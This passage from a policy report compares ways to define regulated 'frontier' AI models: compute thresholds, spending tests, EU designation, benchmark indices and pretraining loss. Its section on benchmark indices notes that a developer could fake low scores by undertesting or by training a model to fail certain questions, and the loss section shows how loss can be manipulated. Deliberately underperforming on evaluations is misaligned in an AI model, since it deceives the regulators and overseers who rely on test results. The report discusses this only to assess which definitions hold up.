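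Neither bill is close to becoming law. In August, a House Democrat was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By the end of November, federal AI legislation had largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may revive the legislation.

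### A threshold that moves

A legislature could write a rule for updating the compute threshold instead of choosing a new number. However, the two sensible rules move the threshold in opposite directions.

If a regulator wants to keep covering models of a given ability, it has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. At a threefold gain each year, the ability that took 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At sixfold, it would take about 4 × 10^23. A regulator following this rule would by now have set the threshold well below Anthropic's figure, and would be covering many models that nobody considers frontier.

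The threshold would also depend heavily on the estimated rate of efficiency gains. Starting from 10^26, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years under the lower estimate and 2.8 × 10^24 under the higher. An average rate would correct for sparse designs and better data in general, but it would be too lenient on models that gained more than average from them and too strict on those that gained less.

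If the aim is to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning made forecasts for fixed thresholds and for a relative one, which would capture any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models would meet the relative threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number crossing the fixed thresholds would grow every year.

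A steady number of models is attractive for a regulator with a fixed staff. A relative threshold also has a small advantage in accounting, since it depends on a ratio:

C(model) ÷ C(largest run) ≥ 0.1

If recomputation adds the same share to every training run, it doesn't distort comparisons between developers as long as all of them count it or none do. Differences in training method would still distort them, because a company that distils its models from a large teacher would look smaller than one that trains from scratch.

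Anthropic's disclosure is a serious problem for this approach. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and some Claude models could fall below it. A single inefficient run by a company with spare chips would also raise the threshold and exempt its more efficient rivals. If one company completed the run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov expects in 2027, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, above the current American figure. All the Claude models trained with under 10^26 operations would then be exempt if the test applied to existing models. New, more capable models trained with the same amount of compute would be exempt too.

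A developer also could not easily know in advance whether a threshold tied to the largest training run would apply to it. The size of that run is often secret, and a competitor might finish a larger one while the developer was still training. A regulator could address this by collecting compute totals in confidence and publishing one figure for the coming year, which would amount to a fixed threshold updated each year.

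The EU's AI Act already contains elements of both approaches. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the legal standard rises with the frontier even though the presumption's threshold stays at 10^25 operations. Article 51 also empowers the Commission to amend that threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council have three months to oppose. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons for an amendment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability takes less compute, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations. The Commission would have to decide which matters more before choosing a new figure.

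### Definitions based on the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law should regulate companies instead of models. They would place duties on large frontier AI developers, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models.

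Anthropic's earlier *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave, as examples, cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raises the revenue figure fivefold, counts only revenue from AI, and drops capital spending.

How engineers build a model has little effect on a spending test. A company that uses a sparse design, splits training into stages or writes training data with a teacher model does not count as smaller under the law, because it still pays for all that work. The test also removes the need to divide experiments and abandoned runs among models.

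A $1 billion spending threshold is about as strict as a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, if that many operations cost $100 million. OpenAI spent 9.6 per cent of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024. A company that spent the whole $1 billion on compute and divided it the same way would have $96 million for final runs, enough for roughly 10^26 operations. In practice, salaries would take part of the money.

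A more frugal company could train a capable model and stay far below the limit. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, about a fifth of the spending limit. About $27 million of that went to final runs, which at the same price would buy 2.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to exceed Anthropic's compute threshold in a single run. A pure spending test is weakest for companies that distil or fine-tune other people's models, because they spend even less. It would miss a small firm that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, whatever the consequences.

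A size test can also cover large companies in other industries. A carmaker could spend over $1 billion a year on AI for self-driving cars without training a general-purpose model. Adding a compute threshold to the size test would exclude the carmaker, but it would also bring back the counting problems. However, a low threshold would be enough, and few frontier companies would be near it.

A regulator could also measure a company's compute instead of its money. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the total compute that each company uses to make AI more capable. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything the company does. They prefer to exclude some safety work, so that a company under a limit can still use its remaining compute to make models safer. They also want to leave room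 for serving outside users, because access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Where they are unsure, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. If the exclusions prove hard to judge, they would count narrow safety or product work too.

The proposal is meant to slow development, but the same total could decide which companies a law covers. It would count a teacher model's training once, in the year it happened, without attributing it to any student model. The exclusion for safety is the weak point because the company would decide what to call safety work. Erben and colleagues made the same objection to such exemptions in a model-by-model count. Counting everything is cruder, but an auditor would only have to determine how much computation the company's chips did.

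### Designation and capability tests

All of these definitions use size or cost to predict what a model can do. The European Commission can also assess a model directly, and can designate one below 10^25 operations based on its capabilities or impact, including how widely people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which a cheap distilled model might reach quickly.

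The Commission's power to designate models is the most direct way to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the compute set by the European threshold, but the Commission could have designated a model like it based on test scores and popularity, regardless of how it was trained. A model's provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the decision.

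The Commission needs evidence before it can designate a model, and that evidence usually comes late. A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, which may learn about the model's abilities only when everybody else does. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model. Models that a company keeps for internal use are even harder to notice. The power to designate also makes the law less predictable for companies, which cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will act.

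A legislature could measure capability with an index of benchmark results. Epoch AI, for example, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the law set its threshold at 155, the model's score would be below the threshold, but the top of its range would be well above it. The range is almost 7 points wide, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, which clearly differ in ability, are less than 10 points apart.

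An index based on benchmark scores would treat sparse and dense models alike, reflect the effects of reinforcement learning and distillation, and show whether fine-tuning had changed a model much. It could also account for compute used when a model runs, if testers ran each model at several budgets. But distilled models often do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work, so an index would overrate some of them. A developer close to the threshold would also find it easier to fake a low score than to hide 20,000 chips. It could test the model with too few tokens or train it to fail certain questions.

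A regulator also can't score a model before it exists, and someone has to decide which developers must submit to testing. Testing every model would be expensive, and testing only those above a compute threshold would bring back the original gap. Anthropic's framework starts from compute and company size, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models come to need less compute. But it already uses capability to decide when a covered developer must publish a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. A new model requires one if it is materially more capable in a dangerous field than any the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable ability.

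### Pretraining loss

Developers can use loss as an earlier measure of capability, because they can predict it from small experiments before a large run and measure it during the run. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would pause at agreed levels of loss and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor their models. A legislature could also use loss to decide which models to regulate.

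A model's loss reflects efficiency gains that a compute count misses, such as the sevenfold saving that Tian and colleagues measured for a sparse model. For this reason, a METR commenter quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for setting the pace of development.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a basis for limits, including that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because it can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. Companies could also find better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance quickly once it was lifted.

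Both objections are stronger against a limit than against a legal definition. A law that only requires reports and tests above a certain loss level would give companies much less reason to change how they train. But either kind of rule would still miss the effects of later training. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models started from existing base models, so a rule based on the base model's loss would treat them as unchanged. The same is true of models fine-tuned by another company.

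*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any specific dangerous ability, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The paper adds that companies can manipulate loss. For example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would give almost no probability to words containing it, which would raise the model's average loss on ordinary text. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a million, the average would rise by about 0.07 (using natural logarithms), but the model could still write software or plan an attack. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit on loss would be good, though less good than other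 ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger system.

A fixed loss threshold would also become outdated quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which once took more than a year, takes about nine weeks.

### California's review

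California has a formal process for reconsidering its definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Besides scientific and technical developments, SB 53 requires it to take several things into account:

- comparable thresholds in international standards and federal law, and in particular any federal definition, which it must follow as far as this fits the purposes of the act
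- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and public bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

Because there is no federal statute to follow, the EU's 10^25 is the obvious figure for comparison. Moving to it would be as simple as keeping 10^26, and developers would know their status just as early. The lower figure would bring in small companies, and the department would have to deal with them, most easily by adding a size test to the definition of a frontier developer. Outsiders can check revenue fairly easily when a company publishes accounts. Spending on AI research is harder to check, because a company with other businesses can decide which costs to count as AI research.

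Most of the alternatives do poorly on these criteria. A threshold relative to the largest run is hard to apply in advance, a benchmark index requires a finished model, and only the developer can measure a model's pretraining loss unless it gives outsiders access. A power to designate individual models would also make coverage hard to predict, but it could supplement a simple threshold. The instruction that "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of development supports an addition of this kind, because a model can now reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

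The governor's recommendations of November 2026 would strengthen the duties rather than change the definition. Wider incident reporting and independent testing would address the Hugging Face hack more directly than a new compute threshold would. But if these changes apply only to models that have already passed 10^26 operations, testing during training would start late for the largest models and would never start for most of the 2026 Claude models.

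A new definition would bind only California, so the three states would have different ones until New York and Illinois followed.

### The options compared

The table compares how each definition works with the design choices that cause problems for the current one. "Compute in use" means the extra operations that users run to get better answers.

| Definition | Sparse models | Training in stages | Distillation | Fine-tuning by others | Compute in use |
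|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 with a size test | Covers more, but misses DeepSeek-V3 | Fewer disputes for large models, more for small ones | Covers students of large developers in risk reports | Unclear whose compute counts | Not counted |
| Threshold that falls with efficiency | Corrects for the average gain only | Needs the same counting rules | Corrects for the average gain only | Same uncertainty | Not counted |
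| A tenth of the largest run | Misses more as runs grow | Shared errors cancel | Misses more as runs grow | Same uncertainty | Not counted |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Unaffected | Unaffected | Misses small companies with borrowed teachers | Misses small companies | Unaffected |
| Designation by a regulator | Covers, once noticed | Covers, once noticed | Covers, once noticed | Covers, once noticed | Can be considered |
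| Benchmark index | Covers | Covers | Covers, but overrates some students | Covers if someone retests | Depends on the test budget |
| Pretraining loss | Covers | Misses reinforcement learning | Misses distillation after pretraining | Misses | Not counted |
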